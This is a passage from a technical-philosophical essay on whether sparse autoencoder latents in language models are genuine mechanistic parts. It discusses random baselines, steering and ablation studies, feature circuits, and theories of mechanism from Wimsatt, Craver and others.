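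Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They kept the decoder directions fixed at random values in one version and the encoder fixed at random values in another. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move only if its similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. Probing accuracy is measured using a single latent, and guessing would give 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

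| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had nearly the same average label score as the trained SAE (0.88 and 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs on the usual tests, and that passing these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

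No single random version does as well as the trained SAE on every measure, so "match" is somewhat too strong. The headline comparison uses the best random version for each measure. Across two models, three layers and three seeds, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Small differences are hard to detect with only three seeds.

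The soft-frozen SAE's latents can also align substantially with features of the network, even though they stay close to their random starting directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This alignment may be why the latents are easy to label and useful for editing.

Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds would expose random dictionaries that score well. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs start from different random directions, and a latent in each moves as close as it can to the same feature, reaching a similarity of 0.6. The two latents share only that component, so their similarity to each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7. Dictionaries with fixed random decoders would have almost no latents in common. The recurrence of latents in ordinary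 SAEs therefore can't come from the mechanism that lets random dictionaries score well, provided the seeds differ. That condition matters because an SAE can perform well while staying close to its initial directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that one ordinary SAE explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of training, compared with 86 percent at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

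Comparisons between dictionary latents and probes need a random baseline. In the probing results, a single latent from a fixed random dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.69, mainly because the best of tens of thousands of random directions will fit many concepts fairly well. A latent that predicts "happy tweet" is therefore evidence only to the extent that it predicts the concept better than the best latent in a random dictionary of the same size.

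### The mechanistic-validity project's grading

The mechanistic-validity project judges interpretability claims by criteria from the philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Its undated *Case Study* of SAE features places them in the two lowest grades. Most latents are "proposed", meaning researchers have identified and labeled them but have little evidence that the network uses them. The strongest latents come close to "causally suggestive". They reappear when the SAE is retrained with new seeds, have coherent decoder directions and change the model's output when researchers increase their activity.

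The project lists three main gaps in the evidence: whether a different method finds the same features, whether another training run does, and whether the label is right. Its multitrait-multimethod matrix covers two SAE seeds, probes and an analysis of the weights, but the only entry is low-to-moderate agreement between the seeds. The project reports that "no cross-method comparisons exist".

That statement is wrong, because Chanin and colleagues compared latents with probes for first letters in 2024, and the studies of ICA, PCA and proteins made other comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found partial agreement between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, so the page is also wrong that nobody has tested whether latents survive a change of training data. Ognev and colleagues have trained one dictionary for four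 families of models, although the page lists tests across architectures as missing. The page describes agreement between seeds as low for most of the dictionary, which is true of Llama 3 8B but not of GPT-2, where most latents reappear across seeds.

Other parts of the grading are sound. Tests that compare a latent with closely related concepts are still rare, and the matrix has no entry for methods based on weights. The project is also right that an SAE constructs the set of features it measures, whereas a probe looks for a property that someone defined beforehand. For most latents, the only evidence comes from SAEs and from labels that an untrained network can also receive. A low grade is fair for those latents, although the published evidence for some others is stronger than the project's grading suggests.

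A single SAE can find real features even when training runs disagree, because a dictionary contains thousands of latents and some can be right while others are not. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, for example, each run matched the true directions closely even though the runs disagreed with each other. One of the project's arguments therefore overstates the case against SAEs. It holds that low agreement between runs limits how valid any single result can be, because an instrument that gives inconsistent results can't be right. That reasoning applies to an instrument that gives one reading, such as a thermometer, but not to a dictionary of latents.

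## Do features have causal effects of their own?

Comparing results across seeds, dictionary sizes and other decompositions tests whether researchers can find a latent again, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change what the latent contributes to an activation and see how the output changes.

Hacking based his argument for believing in things we can manipulate on an experiment in which physicists searched for quarks on a tiny ball of niobium. They adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons. They could do this because they knew how electrons affect other things, and Hacking held that people who can use electrons as tools have good reason to believe in them. The same reasoning gives a test for latents. If the network uses a latent's direction and the label is right, we should be able to predict what happens when we alter the latent.

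Evidence from altering a feature's direction is partly independent of the SAE, because the SAE is trained without the network's outputs. But the direction still comes from the SAE. One of Craver's tests for real parts also requires that the intervention work under conditions that are normal for the system.

### Removing a latent

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a latent's contribution. We can write any activation as

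x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where z₁ is the activity of latent 1, d₁ is its decoder direction, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. To ablate latent k, researchers subtract zₖdₖ from the activation and let the later layers finish, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic latent. The difference between the new output and the old one is the latent's effect.

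To measure a latent's effect by removing it, researchers have to keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 0.5) as (2.9, 0), using a single latent that points along (1, 0). The error is (0.1, 0.5), and subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation leaves this error in place. If researchers instead replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and switch off the latent, the later layers receive (0, 0), and the change in the output combines the effect of removing the latent with the effect of removing the error.

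Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a more general edit, which Anthropic's researchers had used in 2024. They compute the error, set the latent to a chosen value α, decode, and add the error back. All the other terms cancel, so the edited activation is

x′ = x + (α − zₖ)dₖ

Setting α = 0 ablates the latent, while setting α above zₖ steers the model by strengthening the latent to push the output toward what its label describes.

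### Steering

In the best-known example of steering, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and set it to ten times its maximum value. The model then mentioned the bridge in answers about other subjects and, when asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. The researchers could predict this effect from the latent's label, which is the kind of control Hacking had in mind. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's ordinary operation, so the experiment does not meet Craver's condition.

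We also can't infer from a single striking case how typical latents behave. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in Google's Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

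They also tested how well each method detects a concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
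| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. Steering with it worked better than steering with SAE latents, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better than either.

Prompting acts through the whole network, so its high score helps show how useful SAEs are for control but is little evidence about whether latents are real parts of the network. The other rows are more relevant to that question. Probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than SAE latents, so a direction that detects a concept need not be the one the network uses to express it. Choosing SAE latents with labeled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

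Bad labels can also lower a latent's steering score, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen relabeled Gemma Scope latents by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering came close to LoRA, which retrains a small part of the model and scored 0.615 in the earlier comparison, but it still did worse than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best pairs of latent and label, after a filter that favored latents likely to steer well. So some latents have strong effects that match their labels, but most could still have weak ones.

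Jedryszek and Crook sampled latents at random, so their results better reflect typical latents. They steered 300 latents of an ordinary SAE on Pythia 70M, using three prompts per latent and the same strength throughout. A language model judged that the output had moved toward the label in 57 of 900 cases, or 6.3 percent. Steering was hardly more likely to succeed for latents with better label scores. With the weight penalty that makes latents recur more often, the success rate was 13 percent, but this covers only the latents with a usable label. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower it to 8 percent. The fixed strength may also have been too weak for some latents.

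Stronger steering has side effects. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models followed instructions less well as the strength increased, with every steering method. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell, so steering harder eventually weakened the effect it was meant to produce. In 2026, Evan Duan predicted the side effects of steering from statistics that researchers can compute beforehand, and Jinchen Zhang and colleagues showed that the way researchers set the strength changes how interventions compare across SAEs.

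### Feature circuits

Latents in different layers can also affect each other. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced these effects in Pythia 70M, using separate SAEs for the attention output, neuron output and residual stream of every layer. The result is a circuit, a graph whose nodes are latents and whose edges are effects of one latent on another.

The method starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each pair, the researchers choose a number that measures the behavior, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then run the model on "The teacher" with one latent set to its value on "The teachers". The resulting change in that number is the latent's indirect effect. Because the latent takes this value on ordinary text, the intervention is much closer to Craver's condition than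 steering at ten times the maximum.

Each SAE has 32,768 latents, so testing them one by one would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the change in each latent by the slope of the number with respect to that latent. It can miss effects. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(a − 1), where a is the latent's activity, and a changes from 0 to 3. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 2, but its slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points between the two values. Here, seven of the ten points have a slope of 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. They keep the latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then estimate the edges in a similar way.

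They tested the circuits by setting everything outside a circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the behavior remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Eliminating the ability required removing only a few nodes from the circuit, compared with hundreds of neurons. The behavior therefore depends on far fewer latents than neurons, which is some evidence that latents are closer to the network's own parts.

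The comparison is less favorable once we consider the SAEs' reconstruction error, which made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance of the activations. Marks and colleagues made each error a node in the circuit to measure how much of the behavior depends on it. But they point out that comparing an error node with one neuron is unfair, because the error is a whole vector that nobody has decomposed. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely hurt the model's performance, while removing those of the attention and neuron outputs did less damage. The latents therefore didn't capture everything the network used, and some of its parts may be in the errors.

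The circuits that people can read also account for only part of a model's behavior. One circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the inserted clause, and others promote a verb form. The mechanism is understandable, but it accounted for only 21 percent of the behavior.

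### Localized effects in networks that solve equations

*PhysSAE* seems to show that causal effects can be stable even when the latents are not. It covers six differential equations, with three networks for each equation and three SAEs for each network. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there. Only 1.5 percent of matched latents from different SAE seeds had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean was about 0.35.

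*PhysSAE* ablated the latent whose activity best matched each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution. It then measured what fraction of all positions and times contained 80 percent of the change in the output. The average was 32 percent for SAE latents and 59 percent for both PCA and ICA. The paper concludes that this localization is a property of the network and not of a particular dictionary.

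The study did not test whether localization survives a change of dictionary, because it compared localization across seeds of the network, while the low cosine similarity comes from comparing seeds of the SAE. The text also reports that the localization measure varied by less than 0.05 for four equations, but the table it refers to gives standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.33.

The localization also follows largely from sparsity. The last layer of these networks is linear, so ablating a latent changes the output at each point in proportion to the latent's activity there, and the effect is as localized as the activity. The SAE's penalty makes latents inactive at most points, whereas PCA has no such penalty. A fairer comparison is with other latents of similar average activity, which the researchers also ablated. By the paper's definition, these controls were more localized than the chosen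 latents for four of the six equations, although the researchers count those four as successes.

### Why an effect does not identify a unit

These networks also show why having a causal effect does not establish that a latent is one unit. For five of the six equations, the output is a single number, a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer. The weights form one direction, and a latent affects the output only through its component along that direction, so any latent not at right angles to it has an effect. All 512 latents in an SAE can therefore have causal effects, and so can all the latents in a second SAE with entirely different directions, even though the output depends on only one direction in the layer.

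A similar argument applies to a language model, although its later layers read many directions. A small push along any direction changes a given output in proportion to the cosine between that direction and the one the output is most sensitive to. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the most sensitive one. A push along a random direction therefore needs to be about 28 times as strong as one along the most sensitive direction to change the output as much, provided the response stays proportional. Researchers can thus produce a chosen effect with an arbitrary direction if they push hard enough, along with many effects they did not choose. Consistent with this, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points were as good for editing facts as fully trained ones.

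Joshi and colleagues set a similar limit on claims about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more often, we can conclude that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that we have found the refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new kinds of prompts.

Specificity provides stronger evidence. An SAE can cover the three-dimensional concept described earlier equally well with latents along the axes or along a rotated set of directions. If the next layer has six neurons, each responding to one direction along one axis, and the activation is (3, 0, 0), only the neuron for the positive direction of the first axis is active. Ablating the latent along that axis turns this neuron off and changes no other neuron.

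An SAE with the rotated set represents the same activation with three latents. If we ablate the one along r₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, whose activity is 2, the activation becomes (1.67, −1.33, 0.67). The first neuron drops from 3 to 1.67, and two inactive neurons become active. Both ablations have an effect, but only the one in the unrotated set changes a single direction that the network reads. If the next layer read all directions evenly, neither set would be more specific. In superposition, even the correct directions overlap slightly, so small side effects do not count against a latent.

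Marks and colleagues report that ablating latents, which were active at normal strength, selectively changed what a classifier relied on. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using texts in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced texts, its predictions matched gender 87 percent of the time and profession only 62 percent. The researchers then ablated the latents that influenced the classifier but that a person had judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for gender fell to 54 percent, close to guessing, and accuracy for profession rose to 88.5 percent. Because the researchers ablated these latents together, the result is stronger evidence for the group as a whole than for its division into individual latents.

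### The same effect from another dictionary

If a latent is a part of the network, ablating it should have the same effect as ablating its match in an SAE trained from another seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched every sampled latent one-to-one with a latent in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

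The output test ablates the two latents of a pair separately and compares the changes in the network's final output. If δ is the change from the first latent and δ′ the change from its match, the output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with the sums taken over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose effect has the right direction but half the size has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes. The last column of the table counts only strong matches, those in which the decoder directions and the encoder rows both have a cosine above 0.7.

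| Network and layer | Latents | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

Li developed the test on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 1,038 pairs (41 percent) passed. So in DINOv2, more pairs passed at the later layer, and halving the dictionary raised the number again. The layer may not be the cause of the difference between layers, because the layer 6 SAEs were also very dense, with 552 latents active at a time.

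The controls almost never passed. When the second SAE had fixed random decoder directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents. For the two settings at layer 11, Li also trained SAEs on random data whose variance matched that of the real activations in every direction, and one pair out of 5,120 passed. Agreement between SAEs trained on real activations therefore does not come merely from the directions in which activations vary most.

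Li also checked whether several latents in the second SAE could jointly replace a weakly matched latent in the first. Even a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's latents reproduced the effect of removing the latent for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weak matches in each setting. These results suggest that one SAE can rarely reproduce the effect of removing the other's weakly matched latents, although the two may cover the same region of activation space, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents.

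The test is much stricter than the usual comparison of directions. Li shows that the difference between the contributions of two latents at the edited layer, measured in the same way as ε, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their activity agrees, and r is the ratio of their strengths. If two latents have a cosine of 0.7 and identical activity, c = 0.7 and ρ = r = 1, so the error is 0.6, far above 0.25. Even with the most favorable ratio of strengths, c has to be at least 0.87. Latents that count as the same by the usual threshold can therefore make clearly different contributions.

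This formula also predicted the outcome of the output test for about 99 percent of pairs without running the later layers, so passing the test adds limited evidence. If two SAEs subtract nearly the same vectors, the network will usually respond in nearly the same way, whatever those vectors are. A pass shows that two training runs produced the same direction with the same activity and that removing it has a repeatable effect. A mixture of several units could also pass if both runs learned the same mixture, and ruling that out would also require a test of specificity. Li's controls do not include an untrained network, so some of the agreement could come from structure in the images that the network passes on without having learned it.

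## Can a feature without a location be a part?

To compare the effects of a latent in two SAEs, Li first had to decide which latent in the second SAE matched the one in the first. Biologists can often match parts of a cell by their location. Two microscopists who examine the same spot in the same cell are examining the same thing, even if their instruments give different results. An SAE feature has no such location, and many philosophers of mechanism take parts to be things with locations, sizes and shapes.

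### Where a feature is

A feature has a location to some extent, because researchers read it off at a layer and a token position. The Arabic latent, for example, is active on particular tokens and contributes to the output of one layer. This location limits what the feature can affect, because in a language model that generates text, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A change at layer 5 on the seventh token can't affect layer 4, or what the model predicts after the sixth token.

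Within the layer, however, the feature isn't located at any particular neuron. Its direction has weight on many neurons, and each of those neurons also contributes to many other features. The table illustrates both points with the three directions in a plane from the earlier example, giving the share of each direction's squared length that lies on each neuron.

| Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
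|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| d₂ = (−½, √3/2) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| d₃ = (−½, −√3/2) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Switching off neuron 2 to study d₂ removes three quarters of the squared length of both d₂ and d₃. Each becomes the vector (−½, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish the two features.

The same feature may also appear at several layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 8 unless something in between changes it. SAEs trained at layers 4 to 8 might each contain a latent for it, and we could count these as five features or as one that persists. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring latents usually have a match in the next layer's dictionary, which suggests that such persistence is common.

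Artificial neurons have no fixed location in space either. Their values are numbers in a computer's memory, and an engineer could reorder the neurons of a layer, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. If parts had to have a fixed physical location, neurons would not count as parts. The requirement makes sense for a network only if "location" means a position in its wiring.

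Neurons have a special position in a ReLU layer because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) a quarter turn to (1, 1), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again, so the result depends on the choice of axes. The finding by Bricken and colleagues that the Arabic latent has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons is therefore a fact about how the network works. In the residual stream, the axes matter much less. We could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get almost the same network. A feature spread over hundreds of numbers in the old coordinates could lie on a single number in the new ones.

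### Why parts usually have places

New mechanists usually think of a mechanism's parts as material objects, such as the protein filaments, calcium ions and calcium-storing compartments involved in muscle contraction. Machamer and colleagues point out that entities often need the right location, structure and orientation to do their work. At a synapse, the transmitter reaches the receptors because the gap between the two cells is narrow, and both would do nothing if the receptors were on the far side of the cell. Craver's 2007 book also counts the position, size and shape of parts as one way in which a mechanism is organized.

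This argument requires less of a feature than it seems to. Location matters at the synapse because it determines which parts can affect which others. In a neural network, the weights and the order of layers and tokens determine this instead, so a feature read off at layer 5 has a definite set of things it can influence, even though it has no shape.

The demand in William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* is harder because it pairs decomposition with localization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the book the earliest clear statement of the new mechanism. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations and the system itself into components, and localization assigns each operation to a component. Both are heuristics that scientists use to find mechanisms. They work when a system's components act mostly on their own, and can mislead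 otherwise. Bechtel and Richardson already discussed networks of simple connected units, the predecessors of today's neural networks, as systems in which localization may fail.

Localization is informative when scientists know the component independently of the operation. A biochemist who has isolated an enzyme can test whether it carries out a step inferred separately from the chemistry of the whole cell, and may find that it does not. An SAE supplies the component and the operation together. Researchers learn what a latent does by looking at when it is active, so assigning the operation "detects Arabic script" to the Arabic latent does not connect two independent findings. Bricken and colleagues' ablation experiment adds a second finding, because it shows how the latent's direction affects the output.

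Wimsatt gives another reason to care about location in the 1981 paper. The boundaries of a table as we see, feel and hear it roughly coincide, and he writes that this is ultimately why we take the table to be real. An object has many properties that change together at its boundary. He takes this idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed using coinciding boundaries to recognize entities.

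We can apply this to a feature by looking for a boundary among inputs instead of in space. For the feature "starts with S", the boundary could enclose at least three sets of words: those that activate the latent, those that a probe picks out, and those that the model can spell. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the probe picked out "short" and the model could spell it, but the latent did not activate on it. This supports the feature but not the latent's version of it. The Arabic latent has a blurred boundary, since many of the tokens that weakly activate it are not in Arabic script.

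### Things that are real without a place of their own

Neither Campbell nor Wimsatt required the boundaries to be spatial. Wimsatt's example is Martha McClintock's study of 135 women in college dormitories. She reported that after several months their menstrual cycles had fallen into 17 synchronized groups, each made up of the women who spent the most time together. One could identify a woman's group from her cycle or from a record of whom she met. Later studies have failed to find the synchrony, so the example may be a poor one, but a circle of friends can clearly have members and effects without occupying a region of space.

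Neuroscientists work with quantities that have no dedicated cells. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from cells in the motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement, while monkeys moved their arms. Each cell was most active for movements in its preferred direction and less active for movements further from that direction. For example, four cells might prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with an activity of 10 plus 10 times the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the movement. During a movement at 30 degrees, their activities would be 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5. If we draw an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its activity, and add the arrows, the sum points at exactly 30 degrees.

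No single cell represents 30 degrees, and all four cells also help represent every other direction. The group does have a location in the brain, but it corresponds more closely to a subspace, which many directions share, than to a single latent.

Wimsatt goes further in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, noting that mental objects need not correspond to physical objects, any more than the objects in object-oriented programming do. Such a programming object bundles data with the operations allowed on them. A bank account object, for example, might hold a balance and the operations "deposit" and "withdraw". Its data may be scattered over the computer's memory, and the system may move them while the program runs, but the account remains the same object, and we need it to explain what the program does.

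Even if a feature doesn't need a location to be a part, features are less well separated than the objects of a program. An object keeps its identity without a fixed address because other parts of the program are supposed to change its data only through its operations. Features in superposition, however, interfere with each other. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value. If 64 latents with such directions are active at equal strength and we read one of them off along its own direction, the other 63 typically add an error of √63 × 0.036, or about 0.29 of that strength. A threshold can remove errors of this size when the feature is absent, but when it is present, its measured strength is still typically off by up to about a third.

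### Must a functional component map onto a structure?

In 1983 the philosopher Robert Cummins described psychological explanations that mention no parts. If you stare at a bright shape and then look at a wall, you see an afterimage that seems to shrink as you walk toward the wall. Cummins explains this by simpler abilities of the same person: registering the size of the image on the retina, judging the distance to the wall, and using both to work out the object's size. If the image takes up 5 degrees of your view, the object should be about 35 centimeters wide when the wall is 4 meters away, and half that at 2 meters. The explanation doesn't depend on the brain having a separate region for each step.

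Craver objected that without components we cannot tell whether an account describes how a system does work or only how it might work. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that the difference is a matter of evidence. Suppose we explain a child's ability to divide in terms of her abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. We can test each ability separately, and may find that she divides another way. So researchers can confirm or refute a functional analysis without finding the system's parts. Weiskopf adds that a well-tested model may contain components that match no part of the system.

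Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, reject this separation. They hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that filling in the missing structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, uses brain imaging to argue that Weiskopf's own examples, three models of how people recognize and categorize objects, are sketches of this kind. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees that leaving out structure does not make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation, but suggests that functional analysis might be separate because it depends on the structure of tasks.

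Weiskopf's position supports SAE explanations better than it supports the claim that latents are parts of the network. Marks and colleagues, for example, describe a circuit that matches verbs to subjects across an inserted clause. If its latents are like Cummins's simpler abilities, the circuit may correctly describe what the network does at each stage, but the latents then name abilities of the network, not parts of it. Weiskopf's later paper *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* gives more support to treating latents as parts. It describes cognitive models as models of components that are characterized mainly by what they do, and these models need not mention how the components are arranged in space.

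Piccinini and Craver's requirement has the opposite weakness: it is too easy for a latent to meet. Connecting a psychological model to the brain takes years of experiments and can fail. An SAE's decoder direction already specifies how much the latent contributes to every neuron, so there is no structure left to fill in. The same is true of a direction chosen at random, so meeting the requirement is no evidence that a latent is a part.

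The theory of mechanisms may not supply a better criterion. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that even the most developed accounts do not adequately constrain which parts are the proper ones, and so fail to separate correct explanations from bad ones. If she is right, neurons are not the proper parts just because they are easy to locate.

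### Boundaries that do not coincide

Wimsatt's 1974 essay *Complexity and Organization* compares ways of dividing a piece of granite with ways of dividing a fruit fly. The boundaries fall in roughly the same places whether we divide the granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, but they fall in different places when we divide the fly by organs, cell types or kinds of biochemical reaction. Wimsatt called systems like the granite descriptively simple and systems like the fly descriptively complex. A kidney is still a real part of the body even though it contains several cell types, some of which also occur elsewhere.

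We can divide a language model into neurons, attention heads or SAE features. Attention heads move information from one token to another. The table compares the three divisions for one layer of the smallest GPT-2.

| Division | Units per layer | What sets a unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3,072 | ReLU, or a similar function, acts on each one separately |
| Attention heads | 12 | Each has its own weights and its own pattern of attention over the tokens |
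| SAE latents | 768 to 98,304 in Leask and colleagues' dictionaries | Sparse activity, in a dictionary whose size the researcher picks |

The boundaries would coincide if each latent's direction belonged to one neuron or one head. The Arabic latent shows that this can fail for neurons. For heads, we can measure it from the weights. Each head in this model writes its output into a subspace of at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction has on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length in that subspace, while a latent that belonged entirely to one head would have all of it there. This share therefore measures how closely a latent follows the architecture's divisions.

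Williams and colleagues argue against looking for one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any of these levels as the only real one. They also note that what counts as a single activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. They recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

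But latents and neurons cut across each other, so they are not levels in this sense. Ion channels lie inside a neuron, whereas latents and neurons each contribute only a fraction to the other. This is Wimsatt's case of cross-cutting divisions, where we can't assume that the account from one division fits inside the account from another. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, calls such partial descriptions perspectives, and notes that they force us to trace causal interactions between variables from different perspectives. For a network, that means following how a latent's direction drives particular neurons and how those neurons affect the next layer's latents.

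Wimsatt's paper draws on Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, we can learn everything about a part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the components developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are. A trained network is partly composed and partly evolved. Engineers specified its layers, heads and neurons, but training adjusted all the weights together, so nobody designed what each layer, head or neuron does.

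The clear boundaries of neurons can mislead us into favoring them as parts. In the 1981 paper Wimsatt warns against functional localization fallacies, in which we use an entity to explain too much because it is well defined, although the relevant system is larger. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text, so calling it "the neuron for academic citations" would be such a mistake. Counting parts can mislead in the same way. McShea (2000), in *Parts as proxies*, argues that the number of types of part in an organism is a reasonable guide to the number of its functions, even though several functions may share one part. Superposition would break that connection, because a network can then add features without adding neurons.

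Robust neurons do not rule out robust features, though, and which to use may depend on the behavior being explained. Marks and colleagues needed far fewer latents than neurons to account for subject-verb agreement. But explaining why a particular ReLU output is zero still requires looking at the neuron.

### What could do the work of a place

A location also gives a part an identity that does not depend on the method that found it, which matters for Wimsatt's test. The results of chemical fixation and freezing on the mesosome counted as conflicting because both methods showed the same region of the same kind of cell. On Wimsatt's view, two instruments that detect the same thing must agree on all its properties. If they disagree, we must either give up the claim that they detect the same thing or explain the difference by how each instrument interacts with it.

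Robustness alone therefore cannot replace location, because we need some way of identifying a thing before we can say that two methods have found it. We might identify an SAE feature by its direction, subspace or causal role.

A feature's direction in activation space is the closest thing it has to a location. Probes, ICA, differences in means and SAEs all return vectors in this space, so different methods can find the same direction. But every vector has a direction, including that of the mixture "cat plus car", just as every spot in a cell has coordinates whether or not an organelle is there. If several methods find the same direction, we know where to look, but we need other evidence that something distinct is there.

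Another defect of the usual matching rule, a cosine of at least 0.7, is that it isn't transitive, whereas identity is. If A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. But directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane have cosines of 0.71 between neighbors, so the first matches the second and the second matches the third, although the first and third are at right angles. A researcher who links latents across many seeds by pairwise matches could therefore treat unrelated directions as one feature. Requiring every pair in the group to match would prevent this.

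When the activations determine a subspace but not the directions inside it, the subspace is a better way to specify a feature's location, because two SAEs with no matching latents could still identify the same subspace. A three-dimensional subspace contains on average 3/768, or 0.4 percent, of the squared length of a random direction, so close agreement on three dimensions is very unlikely to be chance. But overlap between subspaces as large as those of Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents is much weaker evidence. Researchers also have to decide how many dimensions to include, and a poor choice could merge two concepts or split one.

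Neither of these addresses carries over to another network, because a direction in one model's activation space has no meaning in another's. Even within one model, directions in different layers are comparable only if the layers share a residual stream. Where directions can't be compared, we have to identify a feature by its causal role, meaning what activates it and what it does.

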